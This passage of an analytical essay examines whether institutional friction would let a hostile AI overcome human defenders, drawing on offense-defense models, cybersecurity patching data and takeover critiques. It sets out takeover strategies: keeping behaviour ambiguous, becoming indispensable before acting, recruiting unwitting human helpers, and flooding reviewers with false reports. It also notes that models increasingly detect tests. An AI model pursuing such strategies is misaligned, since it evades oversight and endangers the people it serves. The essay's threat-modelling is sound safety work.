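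### Why the ratio leaves out institutional friction

Glaser and Kaufmann assume that each side chooses the best strategy available to it. This is reasonable, because anyone comparing one era's weapons with another's has to set strategic blunders aside. If a country sends a good army to the wrong border and loses, the defeat is evidence about its generals, but very little evidence about whether tanks favor attackers.

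The assumption that armies choose well also excludes institutional friction by design. The resulting ratio leaves out problems like the divided Prussian command of 1806, so it can't settle an argument in which one side expects governments to decide slowly and badly. If well-run attackers need a 3:1 advantage over well-run defenders, a well-run AI might need much less against a government that spends the first week without settling which ministry is in charge.

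In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Stephen Biddle (2001), an American scholar of military strategy, argues that the offense-defense balance depends mainly on strategic and tactical choices, whereas the orthodox theory emphasizes technology. He tested both theories and found that his did better. According to a 2005 review, his later book *Military Power* argues that "force employment", the doctrine by which armies use what they have, does as much to decide battles as the size of the armies or the sophistication of their weapons.

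If Biddle is right, two armies with identical equipment can face different offense-defense balances because only one of them can carry out a difficult method of fighting. Friction helps explain the difference, since an army whose units don't get their orders in time can't carry out a demanding plan. By the same reasoning, an AI's tools alone aren't enough to conclude that it would win. It might have superb tools but use them badly because it has never fought a real opponent. Biddle studies land warfare between human armies, though, so his results don't show whether an AI or its human opponents would use their tools better.

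### What happens when both sides invest more

Another weakness of a fixed ratio is that it assumes the balance stays the same as both sides spend more. If $3 million in attack just offsets $1 million in defense, then $6 million must just offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason why this should always hold. They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, so doubling the spending to complete the wall more than doubles its value. They suggest that Germany would have found it harder to invade France in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much. France's Maginot Line fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, and cost seems to have been a significant reason.

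To study such effects, they borrow the contest success function from economics. This is a rule that takes what each side invests and gives the result the attacker can expect. If A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's and S a measure of the attacker's success, then

E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] means the average or expected value of S. They derive two measures of the balance from the function. One asks what ratio of investments would give the attacker a chosen level of success. The other fixes the ratio, for instance at equal spending, and asks how well the attacker does. Either measure can change as D grows, and that change is what Garfinkel and Dafoe mean by scaling.

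Their model of an invasion has a front with N points where the attacker might break through. No more than M troops can usefully fight at one point, because beyond that they get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. Defenders have the local advantage, so the attacker needs B times as many troops as the defender at a point to get past it. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, which puts D/N at each point. The attacker packs as many points as it can to the maximum. If it can fill k of them, the force that breaks through is

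S = k × (M − B × D/N)

or zero if the bracket is negative.

The paper illustrates the model with ten points and a required advantage of 2:1, counting troops in units of the maximum that fits at one point. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to a single point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. It loses twice that, and 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 get through, and with five each, none do. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because growing investment favors offense first and defense later.

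They use the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies ran a long deception campaign that made the Germans guard many possible landing sites, which gave the Allies the local superiority they badly needed. Even so, the Allies struggled, and parts of the landing force were so crowded that they got in each other's way. If both sides had had far more troops, the Germans might have comfortably guarded every plausible beach. The model already includes one kind of friction, because its defender never knows where the attack will come. It assumes this ignorance, which the Allies had to work to maintain.

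The software model works in much the same way. A zero-day is a flaw in a program that its developers and users don't know about, so nobody has fixed it. Both attackers and defenders look for such flaws, and the attacker gets a usable one when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose that the system has N flaws, that the two sides search independently, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect

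E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort, it gets 0.9 of a flaw on average when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and 0.9 again when each finds nine. When the defender finds all ten, it gets none.

At low levels of effort, the model's result matches the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that defenders gain little from finding flaws because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. In the model, this stops being true once the defender has found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that two sides using similar automated tools may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender.

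They trace OD-scaling in both cases to four conditions:

- The defender can shut the attacker out of any point it covers fully.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where it is well ahead.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and gains something if it succeeds anywhere.

Some conflicts don't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would then mean one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred would mean ten, so more investment on both sides helps the attacker. Firing a solid wall of interceptors would change this, but they would probably hit each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a swarm of defensive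 drones might manage it, because drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain.

AI can raise both sides' investment very quickly because software is cheap to copy and run. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that people still found flaws that automated tools missed. They expected better tools to help attackers at first, other things being equal, but to help defenders decisively if the tools ever found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. AI systems have since become far better at finding flaws, so a decisive advantage for defenders is now more than a theoretical possibility.

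### An illustration with twenty flaws

The part of the curve that favors defenders depends on the assumption that fixing flaws involves no friction. In the software model, a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it, which often takes a while.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe any real system. A system has 20 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other side and of the other flaws. The attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it with probability x(1 − x). The chance that the attacker has at least one such flaw is therefore

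1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^20

Now suppose that the owners install only 90 percent of the defender's fixes in time. A flaw the attacker has found is then open with probability 1 − 0.9x instead of 1 − x.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has an open flaw, all fixes installed | Attacker has an open flaw, 90% of fixes installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% |

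With every fix installed, the attacker's chance of finding an open flaw rises and then falls as both sides get better at searching, as OD-scaling predicts. Poor searchers rarely find anything, and when both sides search very well, the defender has nearly always found the same flaws as the attacker. With a tenth of the fixes missing, the attacker's chance rises but then hardly falls. Even if both sides found every flaw, the attacker would still have an 88 percent chance of finding one open. Installing 99 percent of the fixes would cut the 90 percent chance in the table to about 33 percent.

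Friction hardly affects the result when both sides are bad at finding flaws, but it severely weakens the defender when both are very good. People who expect AI to make software safe by finding all the flaws are therefore relying on the conditions in which slow installation of fixes does the most damage.

The example also shows that equal friction can have unequal effects. Suppose that both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, but the attacker turns only 90 percent of those it finds into working attacks. If the defender installs every fix, the attacker's failures lower its chance of success only from 18 percent to 16. If the defender also fails to install a tenth of its fixes, the attacker's chance rises to 87 percent. The attacker can fail often and still succeed because it needs only one open flaw, while the defender has to close every flaw that the attacker can use.

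The invasion model behaves similarly. With five units on each side, nothing gets through. If both sides lose a fifth of their troops to friction, each has four units left, and 0.8 units break through. With one unit on each side, losing a fifth instead reduces the attacker's breakthrough from 0.8 units to 0.64. Equal friction amounts to a cut in both sides' investment, and under OD-scaling such a cut can help either side, depending on their initial investment. Watts's rule that relative friction matters more than the absolute level therefore needs some care, because equal friction can still change the result.

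The calculation covers only finding the first open flaw. The attacker still has to get from one machine to others, gain the permissions it needs and do something useful there, and the defender may notice and throw it out at any step. If a plan required breaking into ten separate systems, each with its own flaws and an 87 percent chance of success, the chance of getting into all ten would be about 25 percent. At that scale it's the attacker who needs everything to go right, as Clausewitz would have expected. But if all ten systems ran the same software, one open flaw might be enough for all of them, and the chance would stay close to 87 percent.

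Other omissions are harder to quantify. Both sides in the example are equally good at searching, which is unlikely if the attacker is a much more capable AI. The flaws are all equally serious, nobody adds new ones, and there is only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model is also limited to one round. They suspect that further rounds would not usually change the scaling, though they had not explored this in depth. Later rounds could matter a great deal for friction, because delay does harm between rounds, when one side has acted and the other is still working out its response.

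### Does the balance ever change much?

In all of these models, a big enough change in technology or investment could shift the balance a long way. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that this happens often. He writes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and that someone at that time might have expected today's criminals and terrorists to do enormous damage with it. Yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the world, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable effect on biological attacks. Tabarrok also graphs war deaths per capita from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes over that period. He concludes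 that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that makes attack easier both helps and harms them. In a follow-up post, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he adds that defenders respond to new threats. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the ships it would lose. The more damage a new weapon threatens to do, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it.

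Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI law and policy, finds the history less reassuring. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), he objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Easy conquest may cause more wars, but strong defenses can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. He suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely held far less than 1 percent. O'Keefe is right about deaths, but territory is also an imperfect measure, since states may have grown by getting better at governing large areas.

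He also observes that the worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. One reader replied that this may only show that modern wars involve more of the world at once. By the reader's figures, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the British population but only a tiny share of the world's.

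O'Keefe's more important point is that a temporary advantage may be enough. Many states have destroyed or absorbed others while they were ahead, and a later recovery in the balance did not help the losers. The risk of AI takeover depends on whether an AI could get far enough ahead for long enough to seize power permanently, and a flat long-run average doesn't rule that out.

Friction also delays the defender in Tabarrok's argument. His navy gets its countermeasure only after it has noticed the threat, agreed on a response, found the money and trained the crews. Until then, the $10,000 drones work. If new weapons spread slowly and the defender adapts within a year, the gap may be harmless, but a more capable attacker might need only a few weeks. The attacker faces friction too, because it must recognize its opening and use it in time. Tabarrok's long record of stability comes from contests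 between human organizations, all of which had committees and tired staff, so it is weak evidence about a contest in which only one side has them.

O'Keefe also questions whether an AI attacker would have to defend itself against its own weapons. Human states usually do, because rivals eventually copy their inventions. But humans have biological weaknesses that an AI does not share. His deliberately crude example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would have to spend enormous sums on sealed shelters and most would probably die anyway, while the AI would be in little danger. An AI might also keep an invention secret, build weapons that humans can't operate, or win before anyone could copy them.

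In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, humans would have to defend points that the AI could leave undefended. O'Keefe limits this argument to an AI that no longer needs human labor for its upkeep. No present system meets that condition, so the argument concerns far more capable AI. An AI that still relied on people to run its power plants would have to protect the air they breathe. The AI would also have weak points of its own, because it needs data centers and humans can live without them.

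In the discussion under O'Keefe's post, one reader doubted that offense and defense were useful categories here. The reader wrote that the technology to make the planet unlivable for our civilization already exists, and that human wars teach us little because the winner usually wants somewhere pleasant to live afterwards. Someone, apparently O'Keefe, replied that a person worried about an AI using nuclear weapons should still ask whether humans can stop it from seizing control of them, and added that humans, "as incumbents", are naturally the defenders in these scenarios.

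Besides having the advantage of possession, humans, as incumbents, start with far more to invest in defense than a new AI attacker could bring against them. The reply allowed for one exception, that humans might not know there is a conflict. They would then have no reason to spend any of those resources on defense, and the correction Tabarrok expects would not begin until they found out.

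## How much friction do human defenders suffer?

Once human defenders know that an AI is attacking them, they have to agree on what it is doing, decide who has the authority to act, and get thousands of organizations to carry out the decision. People who expect the AI to win usually think this would take too long. Much of the best evidence comes from computer security, where firms track how many days attacks and repairs take. It shows that defenders are slow, but that attackers have so far exploited only a small share of the vulnerabilities this leaves open.

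### Where the delay comes from

The theft of data from Equifax, an American credit reporting company, in 2017 had several of the usual causes. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, retell the story from a congressional report. On March 6, the makers of a free program that Equifax used for its web applications announced that it had a serious flaw. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, managers passed the warning around the company, and staff finished patching within a few days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on May 13 and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took about eleven weeks to notice the intrusion.

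Equifax had a security executive and held regular audits, but security and IT operations answered to different executives and communicated badly. The company also relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Years earlier, an audit had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and recommended an accurate inventory of its systems. Equifax scheduled the changes but hadn't made them when the attackers arrived. This is friction in Clausewitz's narrow sense, because the company knew about the software flaw and gave the right order, but one machine went unpatched.

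Some delays have a good reason. Before installing a fix, a company has to find out whether it uses the affected version, test the fix alongside its other software, and plan the change so that business doesn't stop. If the flawed program is a component of other products, their makers have to go through the same steps first. After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in a common encryption library in 2014, owners of industrial control systems and firewalls had to wait for the manufacturers to supply a fix. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that no fix came if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

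Approval by a person also takes time, and it doesn't always make anyone safer. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, decisions move at human speed as long as a human makes them, however fast AI tools supply the information, and a reviewer who can't keep up may simply sign off. Microsoft, for example, hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter code changes on government systems for engineers in China, and the escorts often didn't understand the changes. Such a reviewer would slow a hostile AI's requests somewhat but probably wouldn't stop them.

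Sometimes one defender prefers to leave a weakness open. WannaCry, a malicious program that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency had known about the flaw for years and may have used it. It warned Microsoft only after hackers leaked it. Companies have a milder conflict of interest, because customers suffer much of the harm when someone steals their data. An intelligence service or an AI developer might likewise hesitate to report a suspicious AI system that was doing valuable work for it.

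Officials may also disagree honestly about the evidence. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The report also finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers can miss dangerous abilities. Two agencies could then reach opposite conclusions about the same system, each with test results to support it.

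Even recognizing an attack can take months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. The median intruder was in the victim's network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got hired as IT workers. One family of malicious software lasted nearly 400 days in some networks. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so they could no longer find out how those intruders had got in. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the real delays are probably longer.

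Discovering an intruder is also easier than agreeing on who it is. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, the organizers eventually told the players who it was, but real officials would have no one to tell them. Their agencies would have to agree among themselves, and then persuade foreign governments that might suspect them of launching the attack.

### The objection that there is no "we"

In online forums about AI risk, people who expect a takeover often ask who "we" are when someone says that "we" would notice a hostile AI and fight back. They argue that no one can give orders to all of humanity, so anyone who writes a plan for humanity to follow is wrongly assuming they can choose what billions of other people do.

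They add that an AI attacker could make the divisions worse. It could be useful to some governments, companies or movements, which would then protect it from the others. It could offer a harmless explanation for each step it took toward power, and it could keep doing good work so that shutting it down would always hurt somebody. The result would be a long political quarrel among humans about whether there was anything to fight, rather than a war between humans and machines. Some of them think this quarrel would amount to defeat, because the AI would grow stronger in the meantime. They therefore see little point in measuring humans' initial advantage in weapons and computers.

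Humanity is not an agent, and anyone who relies on a united response should explain who would organize it. But people can act effectively without acting together, and how much disunity matters depends on how many of them have to act. Removing an AI from the world's computers requires nearly everyone's cooperation, and a single government that shelters it can spoil the effort. Exposing it might take only one engineer who notices something odd and publishes the evidence. The owner of a data center can cut its power without waiting for a treaty. Humans' greater resources still help if only a fraction of them are used, provided that fraction includes control of the power to the computers the AI runs on.

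Like any other delay, a long quarrel helps whichever side is improving its position faster. That side could well be the AI if it does its own research throughout, but probably not if half the world's governments have already cut it off from their networks.

### How long do repairs take?

In computer security, the defenders' delay matters when it exceeds the time attackers need to start using a flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers put that time at an average of 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and about minus seven in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers started using a flaw before the software's maker had released a patch.

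Other measures give different figures. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a study for the security firm VulnCheck, reports that for flaws attackers are known to have used, the median time from publication to evidence of use was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker in which the average time from disclosure to first use fell below one day in 2026.

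These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they count from different events, cover different sets of flaws, and mix averages with medians. A few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months can lower an average a lot while barely changing a median. In Garrity's data, attackers were already using about 23 percent of the flaws by the day of publication. A company that installed every patch within a month would therefore have been too late for some flaws but in time for many others.

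Most organizations don't come close to that. CyberScoop reports on a study by the telecommunications company Verizon of how more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 handled flaws that the US government lists as already used in attacks. The organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. US government guidance now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days.

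Verizon (2026) also found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. The data predate the latest AI models, and according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers blamed the change more on organizations falling behind on patches than on AI helping attackers. Mandiant likewise attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to basic human and organizational failures. So defenders were losing ground mainly because of their own friction.

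Many organizations are also much less well defended than the average. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

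Murphy and Stone argue that Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling result has little bearing on such organizations, because it describes what happens when both sides invest more, and these organizations tend to invest only after a successful attack. They have survived so far mostly because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer better targets, and because the police catch some of them. AI weakens each of these protections by making attacks cheaper, less dependent on skill and harder to trace. It also helps attackers work out more quickly from a published fix how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it. In the invented example with twenty flaws, skipping a tenth of the fixes cancelled most of the benefit of good searching, and many real organizations skip far more.

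An AI might collect money and computing power from careless businesses without ever facing a well-defended target, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to take power that way. Controlling a dentist's billing system doesn't bring it much closer to controlling a government. Small organizations that run essential services are more worrying. Murphy and Stone quote a 2025 study in which Andrew Lohn notes that small organizations short of security money often include providers of critical infrastructure.

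### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI has made the queue of repairs longer. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs and reports the flaws it finds to the people who maintain the code, many of whom are volunteers. It publishes running totals, which *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives for May and Anthropic (2026) gives for November.

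| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, from 6 percent to 12, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled. Many more haven't reached the maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic describes human review as the rate-limiting step. It counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, so the patched share doesn't account for the slow process of installing that fix.

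Critics think the results are worse than this. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's finding that Anthropic's detailed public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. That increase probably understates real repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, so by that count maintainers fixed about 200 more in two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products, and that these repairs never enter the public record. But even by Anthropic's own count, about seven in eight of the flaws it had reported were still open.

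Maintainers also lose time on reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analyzed 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Among flaws whose severity both Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames backlogs for the closure of some programs that take bug reports from outsiders.

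Anthropic was trying to help, but it still added to the maintainers' friction. An AI attacker could do so on purpose by overwhelming the people who check reports with plausible false ones. Boyd wanted commanders to do this sort of thing to the enemy. AI can also write fixes, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models often repaired only part of the vulnerable code, so skilled engineers still have to check the result.

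### Why has slow repair not done more damage?

There have been far fewer attacks than the number of open flaws would suggest. Garrity counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period. Of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. The number of published flaws rose 45 percent from the previous six months, but the number newly exploited rose only 10 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

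The share has fallen from 2.7 percent in late 2023 because people now publish flaws much faster than attackers start exploiting them. Most late repairs therefore seem to harm nobody, and a count of unfixed flaws greatly overstates the damage defenders suffer from being slow.

How reassuring this is depends on why attackers leave so many flaws alone. If many flaws are too minor or too awkward to be worth using, a better attacker would leave most of them alone too. But if attackers lack the people to use more of them, as Murphy and Stone think, AI could considerably raise the share they use. We can't yet settle this from Garrity's data, because evidence that someone has used a flaw often appears months or years after the flaw is published.

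Criminals are also a poor model for an AI attacker, because a gang has no reason to keep going once a few easy openings have made it enough money. An AI trying to take over as many computers as possible would have reason to try every opening, although each attempt would give someone another chance to notice it.

### How fast can institutions move in an emergency?

The Covid-19 vaccines are a standard example of institutions moving fast. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccine that December, although vaccines had usually taken many years. Governments paid for factories before the trials had ended, and regulators examined data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete file. A forecast based on the normal pace of drug approval would have been badly wrong, and forecasting the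 response to an AI attack from the normal pace of patching could be the same mistake.

But hospital leaders could not doubt for long that there was a pandemic, and a laboratory test could confirm each case. The virus also could not plan around the vaccine program. Moderna had a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so testing and production took nearly all the remaining time. Eleven months was remarkably fast, but it would be too slow against an attacker that needed only a few weeks.

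Emergencies also don't increase the supply of experts. Murphy and Stone warn that after a wave of attacks, many companies would try to hire security staff at once, when there are already too few. Equifax had spent two years on a plan to modernize its security before the breach and still missed several of its main goals. Institutions short of money or permission can speed up a great deal, but this is much harder for those short of people who understand the old systems.

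Disunity can also help defenders. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert with no connection to the victims, did much to limit the WannaCry attack, though no authority had assigned him the job. He didn't answer to a central command for cyber defense, so an attacker that had infiltrated one would not have stopped him. In 48 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, someone outside the victim organization was the first to detect the intrusion. This reflects badly on the victims' own staff, but it also shows that outsiders can catch intruders the staff miss.

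An AI attacker would face thousands of organizations with different rules, equipment and habits. It would learn little about one ministry's emergency plan by studying another's. It could bribe or mislead many organizations and still meet one that behaved unexpectedly. Having so many organizations protects defenders less than one might expect, though, because many of them rely on the same few cloud companies and software suppliers. An attacker that subverted one of these suppliers could reach all its customers at once.

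Reducing friction can also weaken this protection. Murphy and Stone advise each company to give one executive the authority to order security changes, which is sensible after Equifax. A single authority over every company's defenses would settle disputes even faster, but an AI attacker that deceived or took over that authority could use that speed against the defenders.

### Would people recognize the warning?

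Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, expects people to start fighting back after clear warning signs. If so, the slowness of ordinary security work is a poor guide to how fast they would act. Companies delay patches because each flaw probably won't hurt them, but few would delay their response to a known attempt to seize power.

The objection is that the warning may never be clear. An AI attacker would have strong reason to keep its behavior ambiguous, because institutions tend to hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous. An official who shuts down a useful system over a false alarm is blamed at once, while one who waits can usually point to others who waited too. Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma would then last until it was too late to act.

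Others reply that the public is already nervous about AI, and that weaker systems will probably cause alarming incidents before any system is strong enough to win. The disagreement is therefore largely about the order of events. If clumsy attempts come first, governments can use them to practice and to decide who has the authority to act, at a time when delays do little harm. But if the first serious attempt comes from a system able to hide it, governments would have to argue about evidence and authority during the attack.

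Institutions don't need certainty for every response, however. Disconnecting one system for a day does much less harm than shutting down a country's networks, and staff can reconnect it in the morning if the alarm was false. The Cipher Brief recommends separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions when deciding how much to leave to machines. The same distinction would let human officials act on weaker evidence when a mistake would do little harm. But if hospitals, banks and ministries can't get through a day without the system, even a short interruption needs strong evidence, so an AI attacker would benefit from becoming indispensable before it did anything suspicious.

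## What friction would an AI attacker face?

Late patches and divided governments hinder human defenders. An AI attacker would face friction too, though stories about AI takeover mostly leave it out, as Adam Elkus complained in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He seems right about the stories, but how much friction an AI would face depends mostly on how many people it needs and on what happens when somebody sees it fail.

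### Elkus's argument

Elkus begins with two takeover stories. In one, adapted from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, a villain who can't physically act without help bribes, blackmails and persuades a network of accomplices until it can threaten cities with nuclear weapons. In the other, a language model escapes from the company that built it, turns Western governments against each other with help from China and Iran, and then manipulates China. The humans in these stories struggle to adapt, while nearly everything the machine tries on people works. Elkus's first premise is that only the humans face friction in such stories.

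Elkus then points out that an AI without a body depends on people for anything physical, which gives it the same problem as every general and chief executive. People have their own interests, and they mislead whoever they work for, cheat, or act in ways that don't serve even those interests. He concludes that intelligence is only potential power, and that turning it into results requires help from people who may not cooperate.

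Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret. To learn who would fight and who would collaborate, he relied on informants, the spies who ran them and the officers above the spies. Nobody in this chain had the power to contradict him, so each passed on what the next wanted to hear. Elkus also blames bad military planning and bad luck.

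Elkus's other large example is the failure of American public health institutions to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He compares the institutions' combined human and computing power to a superintelligence's, and notes that they were asking for something far easier than a takeover. He also gives smaller examples of people outwitting machines. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them, and many of the clicks and users that websites count are fake. An AI that studied people through such data would be learning partly from faked behavior.

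Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes takeover scenarios. He calls them bad science fiction because human vanity and irrationality only ever help the machine in them. This is a fair criticism of the stories, but his examples are weaker evidence about a real AI attacker. Health officials needed cooperation from most of the country, while an AI attacker might need only a few dozen helpers and could look for them among millions of people. Even if it couldn't predict how any one person would respond, it could still find enough helpers by approaching many people.

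The comparison with an insurer fails because the AI has to keep its search for helpers secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI approaches 1,000 people and 20 agree to help. If each of the other 980 has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one reports it is about 99 percent. Human unpredictability therefore does little to stop the AI from finding helpers but makes the search much harder to keep secret, although somebody still has to believe the report.

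Friction kept Putin from taking Kyiv, but it didn't stop him from starting an extremely destructive war. An AI attacker could likewise do enormous harm even if its plan eventually failed.

### What robots, money and better predictions would change

Elkus's argument is strongest against an AI that can act only through words. No AI has yet used a robot workforce or a fortune against humanity, so claims about what these would change rest mostly on reasoning, with little evidence.

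Robots would remove the most friction of the kind Elkus describes, because they don't take bribes or tell others about a strange new employer. But an AI with a few hundred robots would still depend on human factories for parts, and it would need people for a long time before it controlled the whole supply chain, from mines to repair shops.

An AI could pay people for small jobs that each look innocent, such as collecting a parcel or installing a server, without telling any of them what the jobs were for. But a contractor could take the money and do nothing at little risk, because the AI couldn't complain to the police. The AI also might not find out for some time. It could check computer code itself, but to check a repaired pump it would need a camera, a sensor or another paid human. Banks also keep records of large payments and look for suspicious ones.

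An AI with better models of people would make fewer failed approaches and tell more convincing lies. It might learn which engineer is in debt and which one reports everything to a manager. But Elkus points out that people change their behavior in response to a system that monitors them, so a model can become less accurate once someone acts on it. The AI also couldn't learn of a decision that someone hadn't made yet. A good model could still be enough for a plan that works if most people behave as expected, but a plan that fails if a single night guard does something odd would need an almost perfect model.

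### Watts's three roots without the humans

Human limits are the first of Watts's three roots of friction, and an AI attacker would escape some of them because it doesn't get tired or frightened. It can read far more than a human staff can, but its computing power is finite, and it may have little if it is hiding on stolen machines. Watts adds that people under stress mistake noise for information. Today's models do too, sometimes by inventing facts. A more capable AI would make fewer such errors, though it would presumably also attempt harder things.

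Scattered information would hinder an AI less than it hinders a human headquarters, as long as somebody has written it down. Watts remarks that people who have held senior positions in a company or an armed service can recall how much they didn't know about their own organization. An AI inside a company's network might know more about the company than its chief executive does. But it wouldn't know that a valve sticks in cold weather if the one technician who knows this has never written it down.

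Watts also warned that the more an army relies on digital networks, the more easily a clever opponent can manipulate the army's picture of events. An AI attacker that sees the world only through networks would be an extreme case. If a maintenance log lists a broken generator as working, a human manager can send someone to look, but the AI would have to trust the log, find a camera, or persuade a person to check without arousing suspicion.

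Nonlinearity limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, and more intelligence extends that limit only a little. Watts argues that some mismatch between the world and any description of it always remains, and that nonlinear feedback can magnify even a tiny mismatch. This is a reply to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought that only ignorance and a lack of calculating power keep us from predicting everything. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days. An AI could find the winner in the RAND model of two armies by running every case, because it would know the rules and the exact numbers, but in a real conflict it would have neither.

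An AI might cope with nonlinearity better by reacting than by forecasting. It could take a step, see what happened and adjust, without the pride or weariness that makes human commanders cling to a failing plan. This is the best argument that an adaptive AI would suffer less friction than an army does, but it holds only if the AI can recover from failed attempts.

### The cost of hiding

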